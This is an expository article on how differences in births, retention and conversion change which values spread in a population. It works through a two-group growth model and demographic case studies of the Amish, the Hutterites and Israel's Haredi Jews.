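# How Differences in Reproduction Select Which Values Persist

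## How births, retention and conversion change which values are common

Values become more or less common in a population when people change their minds, move to another country, or die and are replaced by a younger generation with other views. They also do so because people have unequal numbers of children, and most parents try to raise their children in their own values. A religious community that has large families and keeps most of its children will make up a growing part of the population even if it never persuades an outsider. This kind of change is called selection on values, in which a value becomes more or less common because its holders leave more or fewer successors who hold it. The process does not depend on whether the value is right, so the value's spread is not evidence that it is right or wrong.

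Demographers measure births with the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Where few children die, a population without migration needs a rate of about 2.1, called replacement level, to keep its size in the long run. Roughly two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries below that level, according to *Long-term population projections*. The political scientist Eric Kaufmann has based a forecast of religious growth on the contrast between these low rates and small communities with six children per family.

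### Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory of natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal reproduction), and parents who contribute more to later generations have offspring who also contribute more (inheritance). While these conditions hold, the population's make-up changes.

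Lewontin's argument allows any mechanism of inheritance, including genes and upbringing, as long as offspring resemble their parents. It also does not require a struggle over scarce resources, which was Darwin's starting point. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster.

Values can therefore meet the conditions for selection without genetic inheritance. People differ in what they value, and some values lead to larger families, such as a religious duty to marry young and welcome every child. Whether children adopt their parents' values depends on the value. Researchers on cultural evolution distinguish vertical transmission, the passing of values from parents to their own children, from horizontal transmission between peers and oblique transmission from teachers, media and other non-parents of an older generation. Tamariz,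 Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, surveyed 1,905 students at an Australian university and about 4,000 of their relatives and friends. Students' religiosity was about twice as strongly associated with their parents' religiosity as with their friends' (standardised coefficients of 0.52 and 0.27). For left–right politics the two associations were about equal, and for reading habits both were weak. Some of the family resemblance may be genetic, and people choose friends who are already like them. Students who can get their relatives to fill in a survey are also not a random sample. Still, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues found the same ranking among American students forty years earlier, with religion at the top. If the ranking holds more widely, differences in family size should affect how common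 religious values are far more than how common musical tastes are.

For selection to keep making a value more common, both the value and its link to large families have to last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* compares Lewontin's 1970 conditions, which require reproductive success itself to run in families, with a 1978 version that requires only that traits do. If the children of a devout couple with eight children stay devout but have two children each, devotion gains ground for one generation and then stops gaining.

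Some scholars reject the analogy between culture and biology. In 1999 Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin argued that culture has no real counterpart to reproduction or natural selection, and that evolutionary accounts of culture leave out social power. William Wimsatt objected that an idea has no fixed number of parents, since a belief in God may come from one preacher, from a mother and father, or from a whole town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) surveys these objections, most of which concern theories in which ideas themselves reproduce. Selection through births is less vulnerable to them because people are what reproduce, and a census can count their children. But the difficulty returns with the question of whether the children mean the same thing by the value as their parents did.

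The conditions require successors that resemble their source, but these need not be children. A digital mind is an AI or an emulation of a human brain that runs on computer hardware, whether or not it is conscious. It could leave successors by copying, far faster than any family could. The mind, its copies and its modified successors form a lineage, and selection could act on lineages much as it acts on families.

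### Births compared with persuasion, conquest and wealth

A value can also spread without any difference in birth rates. Doebeli and Ispolatov (2018), in *A model for the evolutionary diversification of religions*, treat a religion somewhat like an infection. Believers convert non-believers at one rate and lose their faith at another. Birth and death rates are the same for everyone, and children start with their parents' religion or a slightly changed version of it. Under these assumptions, a religion gains share only while conversions exceed losses, and family size does not explain its growth.

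Persuasion can spread a value even when the people who hold it have fewer children. Over the past 200 years, people of very different religions, languages and economies have come to limit their families to about two children or fewer. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews the explanations, including imitation of high-status people who had kept their families small to maintain their position. Whichever explanation is right, the habit spread even though the people who adopted it had fewer children to pass it on to.

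Members of a conquered group often survived and joined the winners, so their values could vanish even though most of them went on to raise families. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* estimates that about 10% of clans among horticultural peoples in New Guinea died out every 25 years. Such conquest is a form of cultural group selection, in which groups with useful customs outcompete others. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, doubts that the theory explains human cooperation as well as its supporters think, but the review's point about migration is also relevant to births. Migration quickly wipes out genetic differences between groups, but cultural differences can survive it because newcomers conform to local norms or face punishment when they do not.

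The effect of wealth is harder to classify because it can spread a value in two ways. A custom that makes a group richer may help its members raise more children, which *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* counts as natural selection among groups. The same wealth may also attract imitators, which is social learning and closer to contagion. The classification depends on where the value's new holders come from. The cause is births and retention if they grew up with parents who held the value, and conversion otherwise.

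Survey data can sometimes separate the effects of changing opinions from those of changing populations. Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism*, tracked support for women's equality in work, education and politics in 78 countries from 1995 to 2022, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the average country, support rose from 52.1 to 62.5. For the average adult in the world, it rose only from 52.7 to 55.2, partly because populations grew fastest in the less egalitarian countries. If each country had kept its 1995 share of the world's adults, the figure would have reached 57.0. Changes of opinion within countries therefore added 4.3 points, and changes in countries' shares of the world's adults reduced that gain by 1.8. Births don't explain all of the reduction, because migration and longer lives also change the size of a country's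 adult population. But women with less egalitarian views did have more children, and had them earlier.

### The growth factor

For a group that people can join and leave, births and departures combine into one number. The growth factor is the size of the group's next adult generation divided by the size of the present one, after departures:

growth factor = (children per woman ÷ 2) × survival × retention + converts

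Dividing by two turns children per woman into children per adult, since the men are members as well. Survival is the share of children who live to adulthood. The retention rate is the share of people raised in a community who still belong to it as adults. Converts are outsiders who join, counted per present member. At a factor of 1 the group keeps its size. (Replacement level is 2.1 rather than 2 because a few children die young and because births include slightly more boys than girls.)

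Because births, survival and retention multiply, large families can make up for heavy losses. A group that averages four children per woman and keeps half of them retains as many per woman as a group that averages two and keeps them all. A group that averages 1.6 will shrink even with perfect retention unless enough people join from outside.

Multiplying average family size by average retention can give the wrong growth rate if retention is averaged over families instead of children. Suppose half the families in a community have two children and keep both, while the other half have ten and keep two. The average family has six children, and the average retention rate across families is 60%, which suggests that 3.6 children stay per couple, a growth factor of 1.8. But every couple has two children who stay, so the community does not grow. The correct retention rate is the share of all children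 who stay, which is 4 of every 12, or one third. Samir Okasha, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on natural selection, makes the general point that the parents with many offspring have to be the ones whose offspring carry the trait. It is not enough that holders of the trait have many offspring and that offspring on the whole resemble their parents.

To compare two groups, A and B, take the odds, i.e. the number of people in A divided by the number in B. If nobody switches between them, each generation multiplies the odds by the ratio of the growth factors. In logarithms the multiplication becomes a fixed step:

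log(odds after t generations) = log(odds at the start) + t × log(growth factor of A ÷ growth factor of B)

The rise is a straight line when plotted this way, but as a share of the population it is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat while A is tiny, steep around the middle, and flat again near 100%. A group may stay below 1% for several generations with little visible change in its share, although its odds are rising just as fast then as later.

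### Two groups, one of which loses members to the other

Let A have 6 children per woman and lose 15% of them to B, which has 1.6 children per woman and loses nobody. All children survive, and leavers take on B's family size at once. The growth factors are 3 × 0.85 = 2.55 for A and 0.8 for B before counting the newcomers. With A and B standing for the present number of adults, the next generation is:

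A next = 2.55 × A

B next = 0.8 × B + 0.45 × A

Adults in A have three children each, and 15% of those children leave, which gives the 0.45. The two lines give the following figures for a starting population of a million people, a thousand of them in A.

| Generation | Adults in A | Adults in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2,550 | 800,000 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 6,500 | 641,000 | 1.0% |
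| 3 | 16,600 | 516,000 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 42,300 | 420,000 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 108,000 | 355,000 | 23% |
| 6 | 275,000 | 333,000 | 45% |
| 7 | 701,000 | 390,000 | 64% |
| 8 | 1,788,000 | 627,000 | 74% |

Group A passes half of the population in the seventh generation, roughly two centuries after the start. Before then, the total population falls by more than half, because almost everyone belongs to B for the first few generations and B does not replace itself. If A had started ten times larger, it would have reached each milestone only about two generations sooner.

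For the first five generations the straight-line formula is almost exact, because A is too small for its leavers to make much difference to B. In the sixth generation A's share is 45%, but it would have been 51% if the leavers had gone abroad instead of joining B. A's share eventually levels off near 80%, whereas it would approach 100% if no one switched into B.

### Why the share levels off

By the seventh generation B is growing again, although its women still have only 1.6 children on average, because more people now join it from A each generation than it loses through low births. Eventually both groups grow at A's rate, multiplying by 2.55 each generation. At that point about 69% of the adults in B grew up in A.

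A short formula gives the level. Write F for A's children per adult before anyone leaves (3 in the example):

final share of A = (growth factor of A − growth factor of B) ÷ (F − growth factor of B)

With 15% leaving, A's final share is 1.75 ÷ 2.2, or 79.5%. If half of A's children leave, its growth factor drops to 1.5 and its final share to 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%. A also approaches that share more slowly, reaching only about 6.5% in the seventh generation. To end up with a majority, A has to keep more than about 63% of its children. With the same fertility difference of nearly four to one, A can therefore end up anywhere from near-total dominance to a permanent minority, depending on retention alone.

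Other models level off as the example does. Campbell and Preston (1993), in *Differential Fertility and the Distribution of Traits*, examined an old fear that average IQ would fall because people with lower scores had more children. They showed that, under a wide range of conditions, the distribution of scores eventually stops changing if fertility differences stay constant. *Economic dynamics with differential fertility* (2025) finds conditions for a similar steady state in which parents hand down capital. In both cases, some children end up in a different category from their parents, and this movement eventually cancels the effect of the difference in births.

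*Differential Fertility, Intergenerational Educational Mobility, and Racial Inequality* examines education and fertility among black and white women in the United States from 1925 to 1995. Women with less education generally had more children, which should have lowered the average level of education. But the effect almost disappeared because so many children ended up with a different level of education from their mothers.

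The exact level, however, depends on an assumption about why people leave. In the example, 15% of A's children go to B whether B is nearly everyone or a fifth of the population. The economist David Lam objected to Campbell and Preston's result on the grounds that fixed switching rates drive it. If children instead copy a parent with probability v (vertical transmission) and otherwise copy a random adult (oblique transmission), as in the model in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, each generation's shift in A's share is v times what births alone would produce. If A and B start at equal size and A has twice as many children, A reaches 67% in one generation when every child copies a parent, and 60% when v is 0.6. In this model A's share grows more slowly when v is lower, but it keeps climbing towards 100% instead of reaching a plateau, because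 as A grows, a child who copies a random adult is more likely to copy a member of A.

Which assumption fits better depends on the community. People who leave a strict religious group because its rules are hard will probably keep leaving when the group is large, but those who leave because everyone at work lives differently may not.

The two-line calculation leaves out couples whose partners hold different traits, because it treats every child as growing up inside one group. Creanza, Fogarty and Feldman (2012) include these mixed couples in *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating*. If mixed couples pass on one trait more often than the other, that trait can take over even when all couples have the same number of children. A trait can also survive a permanent disadvantage in births if some children always differ from both parents. In one run, 95% of children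 acquired the trait if both parents held it, 5% did if neither parent held it, and holders had 10 to 20% lower reproductive success. About 19% of the population ended up with the trait, whatever the starting mix.

The plateau of 80% in the example lasts only as long as the rates behind it. If A's retention dropped to one half, its share would start falling in the next generation, towards 32%. A plateau therefore differs from lock-in, a state in which values or institutions have become very hard to change for a very long time.

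### Growing in share and growing in number

Group A has six children per woman, or three per adult, so it replaces itself if one third of them stay. The break-even retention rate is 2 divided by the number of children per woman, as long as nearly all of them survive. It is 50% for a group with four children per woman and 80% for one with two and a half. A small fall in births makes little difference to a group with six children per woman and excellent retention, but a group near replacement shrinks if even a few children leave.

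A needs a lower retention rate to gain share than to maintain its numbers. It gains on B whenever its growth factor exceeds 0.8, which takes a retention rate of only about 27%. Between 27% and 33%, A shrinks but still gains share because B shrinks faster. At 30%, for instance, A would settle at about 4.5% of a shrinking population.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, make this distinction against writers who argue that high-fertility groups must eventually restore growth to the world population. Their model is the two-line calculation with switching allowed in both directions. In its simplest form, where nobody moves from the low-fertility type to the high one, the high-fertility type shrinks whenever its daughters per woman multiplied by its retention rate is less than 1. In their example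 with switching both ways, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters, of whom 80% stay high-fertility, and low-fertility women have 0.33, of whom 25% switch to the high type. The high type settles at about three quarters of the population, and the population shrinks by a little over 1% per generation. Mothers with more children do have daughters with more children in this population, which is the evidence other writers had used to predict growth.

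### Earlier childbearing

A growth factor measures growth per generation, and generations differ in length. If A's women have their children at 25 on average instead of 30, 150 years holds six generations instead of five. With a growth factor of 2.55, the group then grows 275-fold rather than 108-fold, with the same family size. Dividing the logarithm of the growth factor by the length of a generation in years gives an annual growth rate, which can be compared between groups with different ages at childbearing.

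Having children earlier speeds up a group's growth only if the group is above replacement. A group below replacement shrinks faster if it has children earlier, and a group exactly at replacement gets no lasting growth, though more of its generations are alive at once. In the example, if A's women have children at 25 and B's at 30, A grows faster and also has more generations alive at once. Ignoring the refilling of B, A then reaches half the population after about 154 years, compared with 179 if both groups have children at 30.

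The data suggest that the timing of births affects which values are common. Akaliyski and colleagues point out that the children of younger mothers enter the adult population sooner, and so affect its average views years earlier. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports rather stronger links between generations in the age at first birth than in the number of children.

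### What the arithmetic holds fixed

All of these results assume that the rates stay constant for centuries. That assumption is least safe for fertility. Arenberg and colleagues looked at 48 countries, mostly developing ones, with nearly 45% of the world's population, and found that family size fell across birth cohorts in all but two. They then split Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and rural or urban residence. Fertility was falling in every group, including those where it was highest. In the United States, religious women have more children than non-religious women, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between the cohorts born in the 1940s and the 1970s. A fertility gap between two groups can therefore persist while fertility in both falls towards a level too low to replace either group. Pronatalism, the view that people should have more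 children, or a policy or movement that promotes it, is an attempt to raise fertility.

Ordinary family inheritance is too weak to keep fertility high by itself. In the developed countries in the cross-national comparison, people over 40 had only about 4% more children for each additional sibling they had. Where six-child families persist for generations, something besides the parents' example probably sustains them, such as the expectations of a whole community.

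Retention also changes over time, and it can outweigh births. The share of Americans who describe themselves as religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019, according to survey figures that Arenberg and colleagues cite, even though religious women had larger families throughout that period. Fertility and retention also affect each other. A community that lets its daughters study and work outside may keep more of them but have fewer grandchildren, while one that forbids this may lose more daughters but have more grandchildren. Multiplying today's birth rate by today's retention rate assumes that neither rate will change in response to the other or to the group's growth. Growth could matter because a majority of the country can't live apart from its neighbours the way a community of a thousand can.

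The calculation also assumes that A is the same in the seventh generation as at the start. But what members believe and teach can change a good deal without affecting the retention rate, which only measures how many people stay. People who leave may also keep some of A's values. At the plateau, more than two thirds of B grew up in A, and some of them will have kept their parents' views on marriage or authority while dropping the dress and the worship. If so, A's values have spread further than its membership suggests, and B's birth rate may rise as they join, whereas the example assumes that every leaver adopts B's low rate on arrival.

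## The Amish and other Anabaptists: large families and few departures

Anabaptists are Christians who baptise adults instead of infants. Their movement began in Europe during the Reformation, and in North America it includes the Amish, the Mennonites and the Hutterites. The Amish crossed the Atlantic in the 1700s and early 1800s. They travel by horse and buggy, mostly speak a German dialect at home, and worship in congregations of 20 to 40 households, called districts. They have no central authority, so each district decides which clothes and machines to allow.

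There were several thousand Amish in 1910, according to an article from Penn State. *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), from the Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, estimates that there were 421,200 in June 2026. If the 1910 figure was about 5,000, the population has since doubled about every 18 years. The Young Center attributes the growth to families that average five or more children and to a retention rate of 85% or more. Converts have added little to the growth. The researchers Cory Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff could find only 154 in nearly a century, according to a summary on the website Amish America.

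### How fast the Amish are growing

The Amish population grew from 177,910 in 2000 to 318,390 in 2017, which fits the usual statement that it doubles about every 20 years. Growth has since been a little slower. The 32% rise between 2017 and 2026 implies a doubling in about 22 years, and the latest year's rise of 2.5% implies 28 years. The Young Center's profiles for 2020, 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 give the figures for earlier years.

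| Year to June | Estimated Amish population | Rise over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 350,665 | 2.6% |
| 2021 | 361,470 | 3.1% |
| 2022 | 373,620 | 3.4% |
| 2023 | 384,290 | 2.9% |
| 2024 | 400,910 | 4.3% |
| 2025 | 410,955 | 2.5% |
| 2026 | 421,200 | 2.5% |

One year's estimate is weak evidence of a slowdown. The two years at 2.5% followed one at 4.3%, and growth over all three averaged 3.1% a year, close to the 3.2% average since 2017. The Young Center also has no census. It compiles its figures from an Amish almanac, correspondents' reports in Amish newspapers, directories and local informants, and some news arrives late. In Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026), Erik Wesner points out that the estimate for Holmes County, Ohio, fell slightly in 2026 although the settlement gained ten districts. In North America as a whole, the number of districts rose by 5.5% that year,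 more than twice as fast as the estimated population. Either districts are getting smaller or the population estimate is lagging.

Birth and retention rates imply about the same growth as the longer run of estimates. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, measured births using a national survey, in which they identified likely Amish women mainly by their use of Pennsylvania Dutch at home, and 71 household directories compiled by Amish communities. Both methods gave just over six children per woman, compared with about 1.66 for the United States. With 15% of children leaving, the Amish almost exactly match the hypothetical group A in the earlier example, which had a growth factor of 2.55. They marry at about 21, but many women have children into their late thirties and beyond, so the average age at childbearing is about 30. A factor of 2.55 every 30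 years is 3.2% a year, which doubles a population in 22 years.

Whether family size is falling depends on who counts as Amish. In the national survey, fertility among Pennsylvania Dutch speakers has fallen since 2005–2009, but it has risen among speakers of any Germanic language who have no phone at home. Wasao, Anderson and Mpody (2021) found that average family size in one large Ohio population fell slowly, from 5.3 children in 1988 to 4.85 in 2015, and linked the decline partly to the shrinking number of farming families.

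### What keeps children in the church

Amish children do not belong to the church until they choose baptism, usually in their late teens or early twenties. The 85% figure is the share who join. The Young Center's *Population Growth* notes that a few leave later, so the share who stay for life is somewhat lower.

People who leave after baptism break a vow, and their church may shun them. Members then restrict their dealings with them, for example by not eating at the same table. Churches vary widely in how strictly they apply shunning, but people who never joined are usually not shunned. Shunning may therefore explain why few baptised adults leave, but it is a poor explanation of why most young people join, since joining exposes them to it.

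Amish schooling ends after eighth grade, at about 14, and a young person who declines baptism has to make a living outside with that education. The US Supreme Court allowed this in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Three fathers had refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to high school, although Wisconsin required attendance until 16. The Court ruled for the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. It accepted their argument that high school would draw the children away from Amish beliefs at a formative age and could endanger the community. Wisconsin had argued that children who later left would be badly prepared for life outside. The Court called this speculative, partly because it had seen no evidence of how many left. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because two of the three children had not been asked what they wanted.

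Because Amish teenagers leave school early, they have no diploma and fewer friends outside the community. They go to work, often with relatives, and gain adult standing when they marry and have a first child. Shetler and Anderson (2025), in *Neighbors’ social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish*, note that single people and childless couples have no equivalent way to earn that standing. Language also separates the Amish from their neighbours, though the evidence for its effect is about people who join the Amish. Of the 154 converts, 24 joined a small network of churches in Maine that hold services in English.

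Leaving may also have become harder because the rest of the country changed. The sociologist Joseph Donnermeyer told The Washington Times (2012) that the Amish lived much like their rural neighbours a century earlier, but that the gap is now hard to cross. If so, retention can rise even when the rules stay the same. How much each practice contributes is hard to tell, because the strictest churches tend to apply all of them more severely.

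### Strict and lenient churches

Holmes County has about a dozen Amish groups, many formed by splits in the twentieth century. The New Order is among the most lenient, and the Swartzentruber Amish are the strictest. Troyer (2022), in *The Varying Fertilities of the Amish Groups of Holmes County, Ohio*, counted live births to women aged 45 and over in five of these groups. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* gives 2005 Ohio retention rates for three of them. Together, these figures give rough growth factors that do not account for child deaths or moves between Amish churches.

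| Church, from lenient to strict | Children per woman | Retention | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Order | 5.76 | 60% | 1.7 |
| Old Order | 6.09 | 86% | 2.6 |
| Andy Weaver | 7.79 | 97% | 3.8 |
| Hostetler | 8.68 | no figure | |
| Swartzentruber | 10.42 | no figure | |

New Order and Old Order women differ by only a third of a child on average, but the Old Order's growth factor is about 50% larger because it keeps many more of its children. The New Order's factor of 1.7 may even be too high. In *Amish Population Pyramids*, Colyer, Stein and colleagues used a 2010 directory to compare age profiles. They found that the Old Order and Andy Weaver churches were growing fast, while the New Order had the profile of a population that has stopped growing. Departures after baptism and families moving away from the county would help explain the difference.

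So selection also acts among the Amish, and it favours strictness. In Shetler and Anderson's data, which leave out the Swartzentrubers, 15% of Holmes County households belong to strict churches. If those churches all grew at the Andy Weaver group's rate, the rest grew at the Old Order's rate, and nobody switched churches, the strict churches would have about half the households after five generations. But people do switch, and splits can create new lenient churches, such as the New Order in the 1960s.

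Farming families are also larger. Among the Old Order, Troyer found 6.88 children per woman in farm households and 5.90 in the others. Troyer attributes this to farms' need for many hands. Shetler and Anderson treat farming more as a sign of commitment to the traditional life. On that view, farming is partly a marker for families who wanted many children anyway. Ministers' families fit this reading, with 6.54 children against 5.89 for laymen's. A study of 37,000 households by Matthew Conrad of the University of Connecticut, reported in Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* (2024), is also consistent with it. The Swartzentrubers had the most children among both farmers and non-farmers.

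Birth control may account for part of the gap. Stone and colleagues compared how quickly married women's births decline with age, which shows whether couples stop once they have enough children. Pennsylvania Dutch speakers on farms without phones showed no sign of stopping early, while the broader Amish samples showed modest signs.

Neighbours might also affect how many children couples have, since the Amish mostly talk face to face. Shetler and Anderson tested this on 5,706 households by measuring how far each lived from the nearest church leader. Living closer was associated with more births among older couples in strict churches and younger couples in lenient ones, but they found no evidence of a link among younger couples in strict churches or older couples in lenient ones. Because the data come from a single directory, it is unclear whether leaders influence their neighbours or devout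 couples settle near leaders.

### The Hutterites

The Hutterites are more separate from their neighbours than the Amish are. They hold property in common and live in colonies that historically had 75 to 150 people. For a long time they also had larger families than the Amish. According to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, married Hutterite women born up to the early 1900s had about ten children each, and demographers used their records as the standard for a population that does not limit births.

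Hutterite birth rates then fell. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*, which draws on a book by Rod Janzen and Max Stanton, dates the start of the decline to the 1960s and reports 4.8 births per woman by 1990. Janzen and Stanton cite later marriage, fewer children and more people leaving. *Trends in Cohort Fertility of the Dariusleut Hutterite Population*, on one of the three main Hutterite groups, finds that the decline began with women born after 1930, who had fewer children within marriage, especially in their thirties. Steven Nolt, who directs the Young Center, suggests that housing may have played a part, since an Amish family can add a room while a Hutterite family lives in a colony built to a fairly standard plan.

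All of this happened despite high retention. The sociologist John Hostetler recorded retention rates of 98% into the 1970s, when births were already falling. Nolt thinks retention is now lower but similar to that of other traditional Anabaptists, and he estimates Amish retention at 85–90%.

The first detailed Hutterite census, based on a 2024 directory, found 58,392 people in 544 colonies, up from an estimated 47,000 to 55,000 people in 483 colonies in 2009. Even the lower 2009 estimate implies a doubling time of about 48 years. At the 1990 rate of 4.8 births per woman, and with retention near 87%, the population should double in under 30 years. Births per woman have probably fallen well below the 1990 rate, perhaps to about three, unless more people are leaving than Nolt believes.

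Like the Amish, Old Order Mennonites have doubled in number about every 20 years, according to Nolt, and many of them also use horses and buggies. The Old Colony Mennonites of Latin America, another traditional branch, are counted in the Amish figures mainly when they join the Amish. Most members of the New Order Amish settlements that began in Bolivia and Argentina in 2015 came from this branch. The Argentine settlement has since broken up.

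### Land, work and contact with outsiders

The Amish began to run short of farmland decades ago. Ericksen and colleagues (1980) asked how population pressure and land prices in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, would affect Amish life. Lancaster is now the largest Amish settlement, with 45,575 people, and families still move to other states because of high land prices.

Some of those families start new settlements. The Young Center lists 43 founded in the year to June 2026, up from nine the year before, and none that dissolved. At least three of the 43 seem to date from earlier years. But Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* (2025) reports that Donnermeyer counted 78 settlements that died out between 2000 and 2024, though new ones more than replaced them.

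The 43 foundings show that the Amish can still find places to go, but a new settlement usually has only a few families, so most of a year's growth has to fit into places where the Amish already live. The Young Center's *Growth of Amish Settlements and Districts, 2017–2026* (2026) puts just over half of the 922 districts added since 2017 in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana, the three states with the most Amish. The number of districts also grew quickly from a very small base in Virginia (9 to 30) and West Virginia (3 to 15).

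Many Amish have given up farming, and farmers are now a minority. On Troyer's figures, non-farming families have about one child fewer. With 5.9 children and the Old Order's retention of 86%, they still have a growth factor of about 2.5. The larger risk is that work outside the community leads more children to leave. Greksa and Korbin (2002) found no such effect in the settlement around Geauga County, Ohio, where most men had become wage labourers, but they contrast it with Lancaster, where departures did rise. The difference may depend on whether Amish workers still spend the day with other Amish.

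Technology brings the Amish into closer contact with outsiders, even at home. The more lenient churches allow mobile phones for calls and texts, and some businesses use computers with filtered internet access. In Lancaster, recent disputes have produced several new factions, some of them much less traditional. Wesner points out that any faction that adopted cars would drop out of the Amish total, because the Young Center counts only groups that use horses and buggies. The population figures could therefore fall without any family leaving its church. Similarly, continued growth in the total shows that people have kept the buggy, but not whether they have kept other traditions.

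Shetler and Anderson cite a projection that there will be close to a million Amish by 2050 if no large splits of this kind occur. The population would reach nearly 890,000 by then if it grew at its average rate since 2017, or about 760,000 if it grew at the latest year's rate. Either total would be well under 1% of the American population. The economist Robin Hanson forecasts that insular, fertile groups will eventually dominate, which would require such growth to last far longer. If the Amish kept doubling every 22 years, they would need about 190 years to reach 170 million, roughly half the present population of the United States.

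## Haredi Jews in Israel: fast growth, falling births and people who leave

Haredi Jews, also called ultra-Orthodox, follow a strict form of Orthodox Judaism. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2025) describes three principles that guide Haredi life in Israel: obedience to rabbis, separation from the rest of society, and Torah study as the main duty of men. Many men study full-time, first in a yeshiva and after marriage in a kollel, and in most young couples the wife is the main earner. Like the Amish, Haredim marry young and have about six children, most of whom stay Haredi. But Haredim already make up about an eighth of Israel's population, so their growth affects the whole country.

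Israel's Haredi population grew from about 20,600 in 1948, or 2.6% of the total, to 1.31 million in 2025, or 12.9%. The number of Haredim rose 64-fold, but their share rose only fivefold because the rest of the population grew about elevenfold. Haredi growth was fastest in the early decades, at around 7% a year, when Orthodox communities were still arriving from Europe. It averaged 4.3% from the 1970s to the early 2000s and has slowed since. Other Israelis also have fairly large families, averaging 2.3 children per non-Haredi Jewish woman and 2.6 per Arab woman, so the Haredi advantage in births is smaller than the Amish advantage over other Americans.

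### Who counts as Haredi

Israel has no official method for identifying Haredim, according to The Jerusalem Post. Researchers have used self-description, schooling and votes for Haredi parties, and the choice affects the results. *Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025), a yearbook from the Israel Democracy Institute, gives a Haredi population of 1.45 million, or 14.3% of the country's total, and a fertility rate of 6.5 children per woman. Regev and Miletzky put the rate at 6.2.

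The 14.3% figure is the 2025 value in a projection that Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics made from 2015 data, using a survey in which adults say how religious they are. Regev and Miletzky, who work at the Institute for Strategy and Haredi Policy, used government records instead. Their algorithm identifies Haredim from evidence such as where they live and which schools they attended.

Researchers at the Israel Democracy Institute also get a lower figure when they use records. *Haredim in Israel 2050* (Malach, Yakir and Kenneth Portal, 2026) counts people as Haredi if more than half of their family attended a Haredi high school. By that rule, Haredim were 11.5% of the population in 2020, against 12.6% in the official projection, and will be 14.5% in 2030. The midpoint of the 2020 and 2030 shares, 13%, is almost exactly Regev and Miletzky's figure for 2025. The two institutes' estimates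 of the community's size therefore differ much less than their headline numbers do.

The two fertility rates also cover different women, since the 6.5 is for those who called themselves Haredi in 2021–2023 and the 6.2 is for those the algorithm identified as Haredi. Women at the edge of the community may explain the gap. The algorithm might still count a woman who went to Haredi schools, has three children and now calls herself religious rather than Haredi, which would lower the 6.2 but not the 6.5.

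### Births, leavers and joiners

Births minus deaths add 3.85% a year to the Haredi population. After subtracting net exits (people who leave minus people who join), Regev and Miletzky put growth at 3.45%. Net exits therefore remove about a tenth of the growth and lengthen the doubling time from about 18 years to 20.

They estimate that 13.5% of young Haredim leave and that 1.5% of young non-Haredi Jews join. Israel has about 3.2 non-Haredi Jews aged 15 to 19 for every Haredi of that age, so that 1.5% amounts to nearly 5 joiners for every 100 young Haredim. These joiners replace about a third of those who leave, whereas the Amish gain almost nobody from outside.

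If all children survive, 6.2 children per woman and 86.5% retention give a growth factor of about 2.7, or 2.8 counting people who join. The Amish figure was 2.55. Most people who leave presumably become non-Haredi Jews, and in the earlier two-group example, this kind of flow into the other group made the growing group's share level off.

### Fertility rose before it fell

Regev and Miletzky divide Haredim into Litvak, Hasidic and Sephardic streams, and count Chabad, a Hasidic movement with about 52,000 members in Israel, separately. The Litvak and Hasidic streams come from Eastern Europe. Litvaks put most weight on scholarship, while Hasidim belong to courts, each led by a rebbe. Sephardic Haredim have roots in North Africa and the Middle East.

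| Stream | People in 2025 | Births per woman, 1955 | Peak, 2000–2003 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 450,000 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Sephardic | 424,000 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| Hasidic | 384,000 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| All Haredim | 1,310,000 | 4.8 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

Very large families are fairly recent among Haredim of European origin. Litvak fertility doubled in 45 years, which is probably too fast to be explained only by larger families outbreeding smaller ones. Regev and Miletzky link the rise to the "society of learners", the ideal of full-time study for men, which took hold in the late 1970s. It seems that the whole community's expectations changed first and that this change led to the faster growth.

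If 2023 birth rates continued and each group kept the same share of its members, Hasidim would outnumber Sephardic Haredim within a generation. Selection inside the community would then favour the Hasidic way of life, much as it favours the stricter Amish churches. But someone reasoning this way in 1955 would have expected selection to favour the Sephardic stream, which had by far the most children then and now has the fewest.

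Regev and Miletzky mention housing prices and the cost of living, women's move into demanding jobs, and cuts in child allowances as possible reasons for the fall in fertility since 2004. They also report later marriage. The timing fits the allowance cuts best, at least in the figures for women who call themselves Haredi. The government cut the allowances steeply in 2003, and in Cahaner and Malach's table, fertility dropped from 7.2 in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2007–2009 and has stayed close to that level. Women's employment kept rising long after the drop ended. Regev and Miletzky's records show a slower decline that lasted until 2020, which makes gradual causes such as work and housing more plausible.

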